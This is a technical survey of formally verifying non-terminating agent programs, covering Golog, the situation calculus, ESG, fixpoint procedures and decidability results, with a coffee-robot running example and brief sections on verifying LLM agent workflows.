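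*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) introduced proof rules that are complete for systems with countably many states. If a property holds with probability one, a certificate for it exists. For other probabilities, certificates can approximate the true value as closely as desired. This completeness doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find the certificate.

Language models can write certificates too. *LLM2Cert* (2026) examined 81 certificates written by language models, mostly to find the best way to check them. An automatic solver verified 59, and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, verified 64. Running the solver first, then using Lean on the certificates it didn't settle, verified 80. Because the set of certificates was fixed, these results don't show how often a language model can find one for a new problem.

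### How a correct check can mislead

Suppose a developer models the robot but forgets to include the office. The robot then waits at T0 forever, and G(request → F select) is *vacuously* true because no request ever arrives. One way to detect this is to replace "select" with something impossible. The new formula is true only if no request ever arrives, so if it still passes, the robot's selections did not affect the result. An assumption that no run satisfies has the same effect, since it makes "assumption → commitment" true of any agent. Vardi also recommends being suspicious of formulas that are true of every run or of none, and the same automata can detect both.

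A model can also leave out something that the real agent does. If the coffee machine never breaks in the model, the proof covers only runs on which it never breaks. Bollig points out that models may also contain executions that are impossible in reality, so that a check made in advance gives a misleading verdict. For an LTL formula, these extra runs can cause a false alarm but can't make the check miss a real violation. A claim that something *can* happen, however, may hold in the model only because of an impossible run.

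Verification can easily miss a deadlock if the logic doesn't count stuck executions as runs. Suppose a programmer accidentally writes the pickup line twice. After the first pickup, the robot is holding a cup, so the second is impossible. People in the office can go on making requests until the queue is full, and then nobody can do anything. Claßen and Lakemeyer count an execution as a run only if it is infinite or ends where the program is allowed to stop, which excludes executions that get stuck. With the faulty program, every execution that contains a request gets stuck. The only run left is the one on which the robot waits forever, and because that run contains no requests, it trivially satisfies the property that every request is eventually selected.

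Vardi assumes that every state has a successor, and treats an execution that has stopped as repeating its last state forever. A check based on this convention would find the unanswered requests in the frozen office. But the office would still satisfy the rule that the robot never picks up a second cup, because a frozen robot picks up nothing. A developer should therefore search for states without successors before checking anything else. If the queue is unlimited, this search can miss a stuck robot, because new requests can keep the office moving forever. Finding the fault then requires a liveness check.

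### Workflows of AI agents

Some agents built on language models follow an explicit graph of steps, such as calling a tool, asking a model or waiting for human approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from agents written in any of four common frameworks. It turns each policy into a finite automaton, combines it with the graph, and searches for a path to a violation. It doesn't need to look for cycles, because its policy language covers only safety properties.

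All 15 policies in *Agentproof* fit this language. The paper acknowledges that the same people wrote the policies and designed the language, so they were unlikely to propose policies that didn't fit. Some of the policies look like liveness properties but are checked as safety properties. One has the form "deploy → F approve", which in LTL notation suggests that approval eventually follows every deployment. Its automaton reports a violation only if a second deployment comes before an approval, so an agent that deploys once and never gets approval passes. *Agentproof*'s version of "a until b" is also weaker than the LTL operator, since it permits a to continue forever without b. The finding that all 15 policies are safety properties therefore depends partly on how *Agentproof* defines these symbols.

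Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 small workflows that they wrote themselves, deliberately including typical mistakes. Five had structural defects, such as a step with no way forward, and ten had no human approval step. The search also found a policy violation that random test executions had missed. One structural check requires that every reachable step can still lead to an exit (AG EF *exit* in CTL). It flagged a brainstorming workflow in which agents take turns forever. It would flag the coffee robot for the same reason, even though the robot is supposed to run forever.

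*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) includes liveness properties. It models a host agent that splits a user's request into subtasks and passes them to other agents and tools, and it lists 16 properties for the host and 14 for the life of a subtask. The first host property, AG(request → AF response), requires that every user request eventually gets a response. The host can't ensure this alone, because it may be waiting for an outside tool. The list also requires that calls to tools and other agents eventually receive responses, which for the host is an assumption about its environment.

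Another property on the list has a formula that does not match its description. According to the description, it is always possible to reach a state in which the host replies. The formula, EF *response*, requires only that such a state be reachable from the start, so an agent that could reply once and then never again would satisfy it. The formula that matches the description is AG EF *response*.

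Neither work verifies the language model. Xavier and colleagues assume that a model's output may send the workflow along any outgoing edge, so their guarantees hold whichever edge is taken, provided that the extracted graph is accurate and doesn't change while the agent runs. They don't check the content of the output. For one framework, their tool identifies human approval steps by the word "human" in their names, so it misclassifies approval steps with other names. Allegrini and colleagues treat the language model as a component that must eventually determine what the user wants and produce a plan. Their formulas require that the plan is produced and that its subtasks run in a valid order, but a plan based on a misreading of the user's request can satisfy all of them.

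## Verifying non-terminating Golog programs

To check the coffee robot with an ordinary model checker, someone must first build a finite model and make sure it matches the robot's program. The program and the axioms for its actions already describe the robot precisely in logic. Claßen and Lakemeyer point out that translating this description by hand is error-prone, and that an automatic translation would lose some of Golog's attractive features, such as quantifiers over people. The alternative is to prove temporal properties directly from the program and its axioms.

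### Situations and axioms

Golog is based on the *situation calculus*, a logic in which the world changes only through named actions. A *situation* is a finite history of such actions. S₀ is the empty history, and do(a, s) is the history s followed by the action a. If Sue asks for coffee and the robot then selects her request, the situation is

do(selectRequest(Sue), do(requestCoffee(Sue), S₀)).

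The latest action is on the outside, so the history reads from right to left. Each situation corresponds to a prefix of a run.

A *fluent* is a predicate or function whose value can differ between situations, such as holdingCoffee(s) or robotLocation(s). A programmer describes a robot with three groups of axioms. The examples here come from De Giacomo and colleagues, whose robot travels between the coffee machine (CM) and people's offices.

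- **Precondition axioms** define when an action is possible: Poss(pickupCoffee, s) ↔ ¬holdingCoffee(s) ∧ robotLocation(s) = CM.
- **Successor state axioms** define the value of each fluent after a possible action a: holdingCoffee(do(a, s)) ↔ a = pickupCoffee ∨ (holdingCoffee(s) ∧ ¬∃p a = giveCoffee(p)).
- **Initial axioms** describe S₀: the robot is at the coffee machine with empty hands, and the queue is empty.

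The successor state axiom above covers every action. The robot holds coffee if it has just picked some up, or if it held some before and has not just given it away. A programmer who listed the effects of each action separately would also have to list everything the action leaves unchanged, for example that a new request does not make the robot drop its cup. This is the frame problem, and successor state axioms are Ray Reiter's solution to it.

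The initial axioms may be incomplete. If they do not specify whether the robot starts with a cup in its hand, a property follows from them only if it holds in both cases.

### Golog programs and their final situations

Golog builds programs from actions with a few constructs:

- φ? tests whether φ is true now, and the program can only continue if it is.
- δ₁; δ₂ executes δ₁ and then δ₂.
- δ₁ | δ₂ executes one of the two.
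- (πx)δ picks any value for x and executes δ with it.
- δ* executes δ any number of times, including zero.

The language also has procedures, and an extension called ConGolog adds δ₁ || δ₂, which interleaves two programs. Action preconditions often restrict the choices in a program. For example, the robot's program contains (πp)selectRequest(p), which picks a person p, and the precondition of selectRequest(p) holds only for the person at the front of the queue.

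"If" and "while" are abbreviations in Golog. "While φ do δ" stands for (φ?; δ)*; ¬φ?, which repeats δ as long as φ is true and ends with a test that φ is false. The original semantics of Golog defines a relation Do(δ, s, s′), which holds when some execution of δ leads from s to s′. In the robot's endless loop, φ is *True*, so an execution would have to end with the test ¬*True*?, which never succeeds. Do(δ, s, s′) is therefore false for every s′ when δ is the whole loop.

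De Giacomo and colleagues replace Do with two relations that describe single steps. Trans(δ, s, δ′, s′) means that the program δ can take one step in situation s, after which the situation is s′ and the program δ′ remains. Final(δ) means that δ may stop where it is. The main rules are:

1. An action can take a step if it is possible, and then nothing of it remains. A test can take a step if it is true, and the situation stays the same. Neither is ever final.
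2. δ₁; δ₂ can take a step of δ₁. If δ₁ is final, it can also take a step of δ₂. It is final if both parts are.
3. δ* is final. It can also take a step of δ, and then the rest of δ remains, followed by δ* again.

An exogenous action such as requestCoffee(Sue) gets a separate rule. It changes the situation and leaves the program as it was.

Using these rules, we can follow an endless loop for as long as we like. We can also prove that it never stops, because what remains of the loop always ends with the test ¬*True*?, and a program that ends with a test is not final. For programs that stop, we can easily recover the old relation Do(δ, s, s′), which holds if a series of steps leads from δ and s to some δ′ and s′ where δ′ is final.

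The new relations complicate the logic. Formulas now have to quantify over programs, so programs must become terms of the logic. De Giacomo and colleagues also forbid tests that mention Trans or Final, because a program could use such tests to refer to its own behaviour.

### Fixpoints over configurations

A *configuration* is a pair of a remaining program and a situation. De Giacomo and colleagues define temporal properties as sets of configurations, each of them a fixpoint:

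| Property of a configuration | Fixpoint | A configuration belongs to it exactly if |
|---|---|---|
| On some execution, eventually ψ | least | ψ holds, or some next configuration belongs |
| On every execution, eventually ψ | least | ψ holds, or there is a next configuration and every next configuration belongs |
| On some execution, always ψ | greatest | ψ holds and some next configuration belongs |
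| On every execution, always ψ | greatest | ψ holds and every next configuration belongs |

The second row includes the condition "there is a next configuration" because some executions get stuck. A stuck configuration has no next configuration, so it is vacuously true that all its next configurations belong to the set. Without the condition, a robot that froze before reaching ψ would count as having reached it.

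The situation calculus can express both kinds of fixpoint because it is a second-order logic and so can quantify over sets. A configuration is in the greatest fixpoint if it belongs to some set whose members all meet the condition in the table. Finding one such set is therefore enough to prove that the robot can ignore its queue forever. In the 1997 program, an idle robot performs no action and only evaluates tests, so the situation stays S₀. The few configurations that the program passes through in one idle round form a suitable set, because in each of them the robot has not just selected a request, and each has a next configuration in the set.

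Proving that a configuration is in a least fixpoint takes more work, because we must show that it belongs to *every* set that contains all the configurations where ψ holds and is closed under the rule in the table. The proof is usually an induction, for example on a measure that decreases until ψ holds.

### A robot stuck at the coffee machine

De Giacomo and colleagues state that their robot eventually serves every request. They give no proof, and the axioms they print contradict the claim.

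To travel, the robot performs startGo(loc₁, loc₂) and then endGo(loc₁, loc₂). The first action is possible only if the robot is at loc₁, is not already on its way somewhere, and loc₁ ≠ loc₂. After selecting a request, the program always begins by going to the coffee machine, where the robot already is at the start:

1. Sue asks for coffee, and the robot selects her request.
2. The program calls Goto(CM). The robot is at CM, so the next action would be startGo(CM, CM), which is impossible.
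3. The robot has no other step. Bill and his colleagues can go on asking until all 100 places are full, and then nothing more can happen.

The robot never selects Bill's request. His request leads to a stuck configuration, so the fixpoint for "on every execution, eventually" excludes it and the fairness claim is false.

A simple repair is to make Goto(loc) do nothing if the robot is already at loc. Another is to start the robot in someone's office, since it is in an office after each delivery and can travel back to the machine from there. With either change, every round takes a limited number of steps, and the robot reaches each request in the queue after finitely many rounds.

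The fairness formula, EventuallyServed, is also weaker than its name suggests. It requires only that the robot eventually perform selectRequest(p). In the execution above, Sue therefore counts as served, although the robot is standing at the coffee machine and will never pick up her cup. If the formula used giveCoffee(p) instead, a single request would reveal the fault. In the repaired program, every selection leads to a delivery, so both versions of the formula hold.

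In *Planning and verification in the agent language Golog*, Claßen (2013) calls manual analyses of this kind "tedious and error-prone". The robot in Claßen and Lakemeyer's version does not travel, so it cannot get stuck this way. But their definition of a run excludes stuck executions, so it would have hidden this fault, as it hides the duplicated pickup line.

### The logic ESG

Claßen and Lakemeyer designed their logic, ESG, so that a computer could do more of this work. A *world* in ESG determines which basic statements are true after every finite sequence of actions. ESG has no terms for situations, so formulas refer to later moments only through operators. For example, [a]φ means that φ is true after the action a. These action operators, X, U, F and G, and quantifiers over the runs of a program are enough to express the response property in one line. The fixpoint version takes two separate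 definitions, which Liu and Lakemeyer (2022) quote in *On the Verification of Belief Programs* to illustrate how cumbersome the older style is.

In ESG, a test is a condition on the next action, not a separate step. An idle robot that only evaluated tests would therefore take no steps, so the 2008 program includes an explicit action *wait*. Preconditions also have no effect in ESG unless they appear in the program as tests, so Claßen and Lakemeyer put the test Poss(a)? before every action a. Without these tests, people in the office could send requests to a full queue.

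As before, the program to be verified, δ, is the robot's loop interleaved with the office's requests.

### Characteristic graphs

The first step of the automatic method is to turn the program into a *characteristic graph*. Each node represents what remains of the program, together with the condition under which it may stop there. For the coffee robot, that condition is always false. There are three nodes:

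| Node | The robot is | Robot's action and condition | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | at the top of its loop | wait, if the queue is empty | v₀ |
| v₀ | at the top of its loop | selectRequest(p) for some p, if the queue is not empty | v₁ |
| v₁ | about to pick up coffee | pickupCoffee | v₂ |
| v₂ | about to deliver it | bringCoffee(p) | v₀ |

Each node also has an edge back to itself for new requests. The nodes correspond to the rows T, P and D of the nine-state model, but the graph leaves out the queue, so it has three nodes however long the queue is and however many people work in the office. Interleaving programs multiplies their node counts, so two such robots would need nine nodes.

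The *labels* hold the information about the queue. A label is a formula attached to a node, and it represents all the configurations at that node in which the formula is true. For example, the label "the queue is empty" at v₁ covers every history after which the robot is about to pick up coffee and nobody is waiting. A label can also mention p, the person whose request the robot selected, so the method can track whose coffee the robot is carrying without adding a state for each person.

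### Regression

To search the graph backwards, the method needs to know what must be true *before* an action so that a given formula is true after it. *Regression* computes this by replacing each fluent with the right-hand side of its successor state axiom. Three examples for the coffee robot are:

- "The robot holds coffee" after pickupCoffee regresses to *true*.
- "The robot holds coffee" after requestCoffee(Sue) regresses to "the robot holds coffee", because a request does not affect the robot's hands.
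- "The queue is empty" after selectRequest(p) regresses to "p's request is the only one in the queue".

If we repeat this for a whole sequence of actions, we get a formula about the initial situation alone. The original formula follows from all the axioms if and only if the new one follows from the initial axioms.

The *pre-image* of a set of labels combines regression with the graph. For every edge, it takes the label at the end of the edge, regresses it through the action, and adds the edge's own condition. The result describes the configurations from which one step can lead to a labelled one. Three procedures use pre-images to check formulas of the form "on some run of δ":

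- **CheckEX**, for "φ holds after the next action", labels every node with φ and takes the pre-image once.
- **CheckEU**, for "φ until ψ", labels every node with ψ. It then adds configurations in which φ holds and from which one step leads to a labelled one, until a round adds nothing new.
- **CheckEG**, for "always φ", labels every node with φ. It then deletes configurations in the same way as the CTL search through the nine-state model, until a round removes nothing.

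Each procedure returns the formula at the starting node, which describes the initial conditions under which the property holds. A theorem prover then tests whether the initial axioms imply this formula.

Claßen and Lakemeyer use a small terminating program to illustrate how the set of labels grows. The program sends any number of coffee requests and then stops, and the question is whether it can end with a two-place queue full. The first label is "the queue is full". Regression through one request adds "the queue holds exactly one request", and a second round adds "the queue is empty". The computation then ends, because a queue cannot hold fewer than zero requests. The labels cover every possible starting queue, so the program can always fill the queue.

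### Five rounds for a queue with two places

Claßen and Lakemeyer check whether it is possible for the non-terminating robot never to select a request when the queue has two places. The formula is ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩ G ¬∃p select(p), so the method calls CheckEG with the condition that the robot has not just made a selection. Every label in the table below includes this condition.

| After round | v₀: top of the loop | v₁: about to pick up | v₂: about to deliver |
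|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no further condition | no further condition | no further condition |
| 1 | not full | not holding, or not full | holding, or not full |
| 2 | empty | not holding, or empty | holding and not full, or empty |
| 3 | empty | not holding and not full | holding and empty |
| 4 | empty | not holding and empty | holding and empty |
| 5 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

In the first round, the pre-image at v₀ has three parts, one for each edge that leaves the node. Waiting is possible if the queue is empty, and a new request is possible if it is not full. The third edge is a selection, after which the condition is false, so it contributes nothing. Together the parts amount to "not full". A robot at the top of its loop with a full queue has to make a selection at once, so CheckEG removes this case.

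In the second round, configurations with one request are removed from the label at v₀, because the robot cannot wait in them and another request would fill the queue. Later rounds apply the restriction backwards through the program. A robot about to deliver will soon be at v₀, so the queue must be empty by then, and the same reasoning later applies to v₁. The fifth round changes nothing, and CheckEG returns the label at v₀, "no selection has just occurred and the queue is empty". The initial axioms imply this condition, so the robot can go forever without selecting a request.

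The conditions about holding appear because the procedure is not given the fact that the robot's hands are always empty at v₁ and full at v₂. Apart from these conditions, the rounds delete the same combinations of program step and queue length as the search through nine states did. Here, though, simplifying the labels shows that only the length of the queue matters, so no one had to decide this beforehand. The answer therefore holds for an office with infinitely many people.

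The procedures can also run forever. Claßen, Liebenberg and colleagues (2014) give two reasons in *Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs*. First, the procedures detect that nothing has changed by checking whether two first-order formulas are equivalent, and no algorithm can always decide this. Second, the labels may never stop changing.

### Why the response property was out of reach

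The 2008 procedures cannot check the commitment that every request is eventually selected. They accept only formulas in which each temporal operator has its own quantifier over runs, but the formula for this commitment has a single "on all runs" that applies to both G ("always") and F ("eventually").

In CTL, this would not matter, because A G(request(p) → A F select(p)) is equivalent to the response property. In ESG, however, a quantifier over runs names a program, which starts from its beginning wherever the quantifier appears. If Sue asks for coffee while the robot is carrying a cup to Bill, the inner part of the nested formula describes a robot that returns to the top of its loop still holding Bill's cup. That robot would select the next request and get stuck, because it cannot pick up a second cup. The response property instead describes a robot that carries on with what it was doing.

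The final labels in the table contain part of the answer. At all three nodes, the robot can avoid selections forever only if the queue is empty. The queue is not empty right after a request, so some selection must follow. If we run CheckEG again with the weaker condition that the robot has not just selected *Sue's* request, the final labels exclude every configuration that the robot can reach with Sue in the queue. The response property therefore holds for Sue and, by the same argument, for everyone else. But this argument needs the labels at v₁ and v₂, and the 2008 procedures return only the label at v₀.

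In 2010, the same two researchers extended the method to arbitrary temporal formulas, though it can still run forever. They adapted model checking for CTL* and added techniques for first-order quantifiers in any position. Verifying the response property requires both, since p has to refer to the same person when the request arrives and when the robot selects it.

### What the method costs in practice

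For ten years, most of this work was theoretical. In *Symbolic Verification of GOLOG Programs with First-Order BDDs*, Claßen (2018) reports that a first, straightforward implementation could not solve even the smallest examples. Each regression replaces short formulas with longer ones, so the labels grow exponentially. Once the formulas reached a certain size, the theorem prover failed to decide within a day whether two of them were equivalent, although the computer had not run out of memory.

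Claßen solved this by simplifying the formulas between rounds with a first-order version of *binary decision diagrams*, a compact way to represent formulas built from yes-or-no variables. The program moves each quantifier as far inside the formula as possible, then treats each remaining quantified part as a single variable. Take the formula "someone is waiting, or a guest is waiting while no one is waiting". If A stands for "someone is waiting" and B for "a guest is waiting", this becomes A ∨ (B ∧ ¬A), which the diagram reduces to A ∨ B. The theorem prover then proves that B implies A, so the formula simplifies to A.

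With these simplifications, the program checked three properties of the coffee robot on an ordinary computer, with a limit of 300 seconds for each:

| Places in the queue | Can the queue be empty after the first action? | Can it stay empty until the robot holds coffee? | Can it be that no request is ever selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 s | 0.36 s | 0.27 s |
| 2 | 0.16 s | 0.56 s | 1.7 s |
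| 3 | 0.40 s | 0.70 s | 45 s |
| 5 | 0.80 s | 0.68 s | no result |
| 10 | 3.9 s | 1.2 s | no result |

The third property is the one from the five rounds above. If we record only the length of the queue, a robot with three places has twelve states, which an ordinary model checker can search almost instantly. Nearly all the 45 seconds therefore goes into reasoning about formulas that cover every possible office. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how confident the developer is that the twelve-state model is correct. The response property is not among the three because the 2018 program does not accept nested quantifiers over runs.

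The second property shows what happens with incomplete information. The initial axioms in the 2018 paper specify that the queue is empty, but not whether the robot is holding coffee. A robot with empty hands cannot get coffee until someone asks, by which time the queue is no longer empty. CheckEU should therefore return a formula equivalent to "the robot is already holding coffee". The axioms neither imply nor exclude this, so neither the property nor its negation follows from them.

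Claßen also tested a robot that collects dirty dishes. With ten rooms and ten dishes, building the characteristic graph took 163 seconds. Checking four of the five properties then took about a second or less each, and checking the fifth gave no result within the limit. The graph is much larger than the coffee robot's because the program picks from fixed lists of rooms and dishes, and each item on a list gets its own edges. Building a complete finite model first and then giving it to an ordinary model checker was far slower, because the fixpoint procedures explore only the configurations that matter for the property.

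The code is available as Claßen's *Vergo*, which includes the coffee robot as its introductory example. Many earlier Golog systems used the programming language Prolog for reasoning, which treats whatever it cannot prove as false. *Vergo* uses Prolog only to rewrite formulas and a theorem prover for the reasoning, so a missing fact remains unknown. Its documentation describes the algorithms as proofs of concept.

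### Noisy sensors and uncertain beliefs

The work described so far assumes that actions have exactly the effects that the axioms specify. Belle and Levesque introduced *belief programs*, an extension of Golog in which actions and sensors can be unreliable. The tests in these programs refer to the robot's degrees of belief, because the robot cannot observe the true state directly.

Liu and Lakemeyer developed a logic for verifying belief programs. In their example, a robot on a line searches for coffee at position 2. It starts at position 0 or further west, but considers positions 0 and 1 equally likely. Each attempt to move one step east succeeds half the time. After one attempt, the robot assigns probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to positions 0, 1 and 2. Its sensor signals coffee with probability 0.8 at position 2 and 0.1 at positions 1 and 3, but the robot believes that the sensor is perfect.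 If it gets a signal after its first attempt, it is certain that it has found the coffee, though it may be at position 1.

The basic statements in the logic's temporal formulas concern only what the robot believes. The logic can therefore express "with probability one, the robot eventually becomes certain that it has reached the coffee", but not "the robot eventually reaches the coffee". To conclude that the robot actually reaches the coffee, a developer who verifies such a program also needs a separate argument that the robot's model of its sensor is accurate.

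Liu and Lakemeyer also proved that no algorithm can verify all belief programs. But in *Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming*, Liu, Huang and colleagues give and implement a general method for one type of question. It checks whether the probability of eventually reaching a certain belief stays below a given limit, whatever choices the robot makes where its program leaves options open. The method computes the highest probability any strategy can achieve, and uses formulas to handle many belief states at once.

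In their version of the example, the sensor is perfect, but a move takes the robot one step with probability 0.8 and two steps with probability 0.2. The program lets the robot choose freely between moving and sensing. One property to check might be that the robot's chance of ever knowing it is at the coffee, at position 2, is at most 0.1. If the robot really starts at position 0, as it believes, its best strategy is to sense after every move. Its first move reaches position 2 with probability 0.2. Otherwise it learns that it is at position 1, and its next move reaches position 2 with probability 0.8. Its total chance is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84, so the property does not hold.

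### Actions that take time

An action such as pickupCoffee is also a simplification. Hofmann (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, describes a logistics robot that needs a camera to grasp objects. The camera takes time to start, so the robot has to switch it on in advance. It can interfere with the light barrier of a nearby machine, so it should be off when not needed. A household robot in the same work has to calibrate its arm before using it and before getting close to a table, because the arm swings around during calibration. If these details are hidden inside a single action, nobody can verify them at the level of the Golog program.

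Hofmann therefore extended ESG by adding clocks and temporal operators with time limits. A separate finite automaton with clocks models the hardware, including, for example, how long the camera takes to start. The thesis goes beyond checking a given program and presents an algorithm that constructs a controller. The controller executes the program and inserts the hardware actions at the right moments, so that the timing constraints hold whatever the environment does. The algorithm works for any Golog program over a finite set of objects with complete initial information, but Hofmann reports that it "does not scale well". A second method fixes the sequence of high-level actions first, so it only has to find a path through the combined automaton, which existing tools for timed systems can do much faster.

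## Which agent programs can be checked by an algorithm that always finishes

Claßen and Lakemeyer's procedures sometimes run forever, and no improved version could finish on every Golog program. Golog can describe a robot that carries out any computation, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell for every computation whether it halts. Researchers have to restrict the programs, the actions or the facts that can hold at one time to make verification *decidable*, which means that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer.

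### Levels of undecidability

Suppose an agent can compute anything that a computer with unlimited memory can. Some commitments are then harder to check than others. Logicians rank them by the form of the claim to be checked:

| Commitment | Level | The claim written out |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never spills coffee | Π⁰₁ | For every n, there is no spill at step n. |
| The robot delivers coffee infinitely often | Π⁰₂ | For every n, there is an m > n such that the robot delivers coffee at step m. |
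| The program halts on every fair run | Π¹₁ | For every infinite sequence of choices, the program halts after some number of steps or the sequence is unfair. |

The Π means that the claim begins with "for every". The superscript is 0 if the claim ranges only over numbers, and 1 if it also ranges over infinite sequences. The subscript counts the alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is", but when the superscript is 1, it counts only the blocks over infinite sequences.

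Checking the first commitment is as hard as checking that a program never halts, because a programmer can make the robot run any computation and spill its coffee if the computation halts. If the robot violates this commitment, a search through its executions will eventually find the spill. The second commitment is a liveness property, so a search may never show whether the robot keeps it or violates it.

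The first two levels stay the same if the agent has many possible runs, provided it has finitely many options at each step. In that case, if every run reaches a delivery, they all do so within some fixed number of steps, so a search through all the options eventually confirms it.

With fairness, there may be no such number. Suppose one process keeps adding 1 to a counter until another process stops it. On every fair run the counting ends, but it can end at any number. By repeating this, a program can follow any path through a tree in which each node has infinitely many branches. The program halts on every fair run if and only if no path through the tree is infinite. No algorithm could decide whether such programs halt on every fair run, even if it could use a device that answered every question at the first two levels of the table. The highest level in the table comes from David Harel's work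 on recurrence and fairness, which includes *Effective transformations on infinite trees, with applications to high undecidability* (1986).

Recurrence can lead to the same level without any fairness assumption. The persistence property F G ¬full requires that no run fills the queue infinitely often. Whether such a run exists is a question about infinite sequences of choices, so the persistence property is at level Π¹₁, whereas the response property is only at Π⁰₂.

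### Three restrictions on Golog programs

Claßen and colleagues proved that the fixpoint procedures always finish under three restrictions:

1. *Two variables.* Formulas use only the variables x and y, and fluents and actions have at most two arguments. An algorithm can then always decide whether two formulas are equivalent. Formulas may reuse the variables, so they can still describe a chain of any fixed length, but they can't state that a relation is transitive, which takes three.
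2. *Limited effects.* The actions are all context-free or all local-effect. The effects of a context-free action do not depend on anything that actions can change. For example, dropping a cup breaks it if it is fragile, and whether it is fragile never changes. A local-effect action changes facts only about objects that it names. Locking a door changes only that door, even though it requires the right key. A bomb that kills everyone nearby is not local-effect, because the action names only the bomb.
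3. *Choices from finite lists.* The program may pick a person from a list of ten, but not from everyone who might ever walk in.

The first restriction lets the procedures detect when the labels have stopped changing, and the other two ensure that the labels eventually stop changing. For context-free actions, regressing a formula through the same action a second time adds nothing new. For local-effect actions, regression can only add conditions about the finitely many objects named in the program. In both cases, only finitely many labels are possible. Each round of CheckEG either strengthens a label or leaves them all unchanged, so the procedure must eventually finish.

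Claßen and colleagues consider a robot that collects dirty dishes, with two dishes and two rooms, and ask whether a dish can stay dirty forever. CheckEG finishes after one round and finds that one can if and only if a dish is dirty at the start. They explain that the robot might never visit the dish's room. But people can also send requests forever while the robot never moves, so the result would be the same for a robot programmed to visit the rooms in strict rotation. The check also covers only dishes that are dirty from the start, not those that someone reports later.

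If we drop any one restriction completely, verification becomes undecidable again. Without the first, a test in the program can be any first-order sentence, and no algorithm can decide for every such sentence whether it can be true. To show undecidability without each of the other two, Claßen and colleagues simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along an unlimited tape of cells, and treat the cells as objects. A program with unrestricted choice can pick the next cell, including one it has never used. If effects are unrestricted, an action can move the machine to the neighbouring cell without naming it. In both cases, deciding whether the program can reach its final state amounts to solving the halting problem.

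### A finite model of infinitely many offices

Zarrieß and Claßen, in *Verifying CTL∗ Properties of GOLOG Programs over Local-Effect Actions*, extended this result to a version of CTL*, which can express the response property. They construct a finite model that an ordinary model checker can search. This is difficult because incomplete initial axioms may be true of infinitely many different offices.

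Suppose the axioms specify only that Sue is waiting, and the program names nobody else. Sue could be alone in the office, or a visitor could be waiting too. "Someone is waiting" is true in both cases, but once Sue has had her turn, it is true only in the second. The model therefore has to record which sentences are true now and which would be true after each possible combination of changes. Zarrieß and Claßen call this record the *type* of the world.

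The only sentences that matter are those in the program's tests, in the preconditions and effects of its actions, and in the property to be checked. There are finitely many of these sentences, and the program's actions can change only finitely many facts, so there are finitely many types. Each state of the finite model consists of a type, the changes made so far and the part of the program left to run.

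The types can be very large. An action sequence can make each changeable fact true, make it false or leave it unchanged, so ten such facts give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of changes. Zarrieß and Claßen's upper bound for the whole problem is 2-NEXPTIME, or doubly exponential time on a nondeterministic machine. In their logic, a variable can't link a request to a later selection, so the response property needs a separate formula for each person on the list.

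Zarrieß and Claßen (2016), in *Decidable Verification of Golog Programs over Non-Local Effect Actions*, then showed that effects do not have to be local. In a graph of the fluents, an arrow runs from F to G if G helps determine *which objects* an action changes F for. If the graph has no cycle, the theory is *acyclic*, and verification remains decidable with two variables and finite lists. The bomb is allowed as long as who is nearby does not depend on who is dead. The Turing machine is still excluded because its next position depends on its present one, which gives an arrow from a fluent to itself. Hofmann and Claßen (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, list another decidable case, *flat* theories, in which the formulas that pick out the affected objects contain no quantifiers.

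Researchers are still studying decidability in the situation calculus. *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026) concerns progression, which updates a description of the world after each action. Progression suits long-running agents because regression, its backward counterpart, has to work through an ever longer history.

The coffee robot's original program violates the third restriction, because anyone may request coffee. We can limit it to ten named people and use one fluent for each place in the queue. The effects are then not local, because selecting Sue's request moves everyone behind her forward, although the action names only Sue. But they are acyclic, because who becomes first depends on who was second, who becomes second depends on who was third, and so on. The 2016 result therefore covers this robot. However, with ten people and an empty queue at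 the start, the robot has finitely many states anyway, so an ordinary model checker would be enough. The theorem is more useful when the axioms don't settle facts about objects that the program never names.

### Bounded theories

*Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) instead limits how many facts can hold at once. A theory is *bounded* by b if, in every situation reachable through possible actions, each fluent is true of fewer than b objects or combinations of objects. The paper's example is a warehouse with a fixed number of storage places and a shipping dock, each with room for one item. Infinitely many items can pass through the warehouse over an infinite run, but only a limited number are there at any time.

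There are several ways to make a theory bounded. One is to block any action that would exceed the limit, as when a phone can't take another photo because its memory is full. Another is to have each new fact replace an old one, as in a menu with a fixed number of favourite websites. Facts can also expire, so that a cleaning robot forgets that a room is clean after a certain number of actions. The coffee robot's limited queue uses the first method, so its theory is bounded even if infinitely many people might ask for coffee.

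The proof of decidability again constructs a finite model, this time by ignoring names. A queue with Sue first and Bill second has the same pattern as one with Ann first and Carl second, and the axioms apply to everyone in the same way. A queue with two places has only four possible patterns: nobody, one person, the same person twice, and two different people.

But a formula may have to refer to the same person across several steps. If the robot selects Sue's request and Ann then joins behind Bill, the pattern is the same as before, but a formula about Bill must still refer to him. The model therefore keeps the names of people who stay and gives each newcomer a name that nobody present is using. A finite supply of names is enough because names can be reused when people leave.

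The disadvantage is that a formula can keep referring to a person only while some fluent is true of them. It can express "everyone in the queue eventually gets a turn" but not "everyone who has left can come back". Without this rule, a formula could state that n + 1 different people get coffee over time, which would be true of the office but false of a model with only n names.

Verifying bounded theories is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case any algorithm for it takes time exponential in the bound b. A queue with ten places has 142,418 possible patterns, and one with a hundred places has more than 10¹¹⁵, so an algorithm that always finishes may still take far too long.

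### From actions to programs

A bounded theory describes which actions are possible, but what the robot is guaranteed to do depends on its program. For example, under the theory alone, the robot could wait forever in front of a full queue. *Verifying ConGolog Programs on Bounded Situation Calculus Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues) therefore extends the result to programs.

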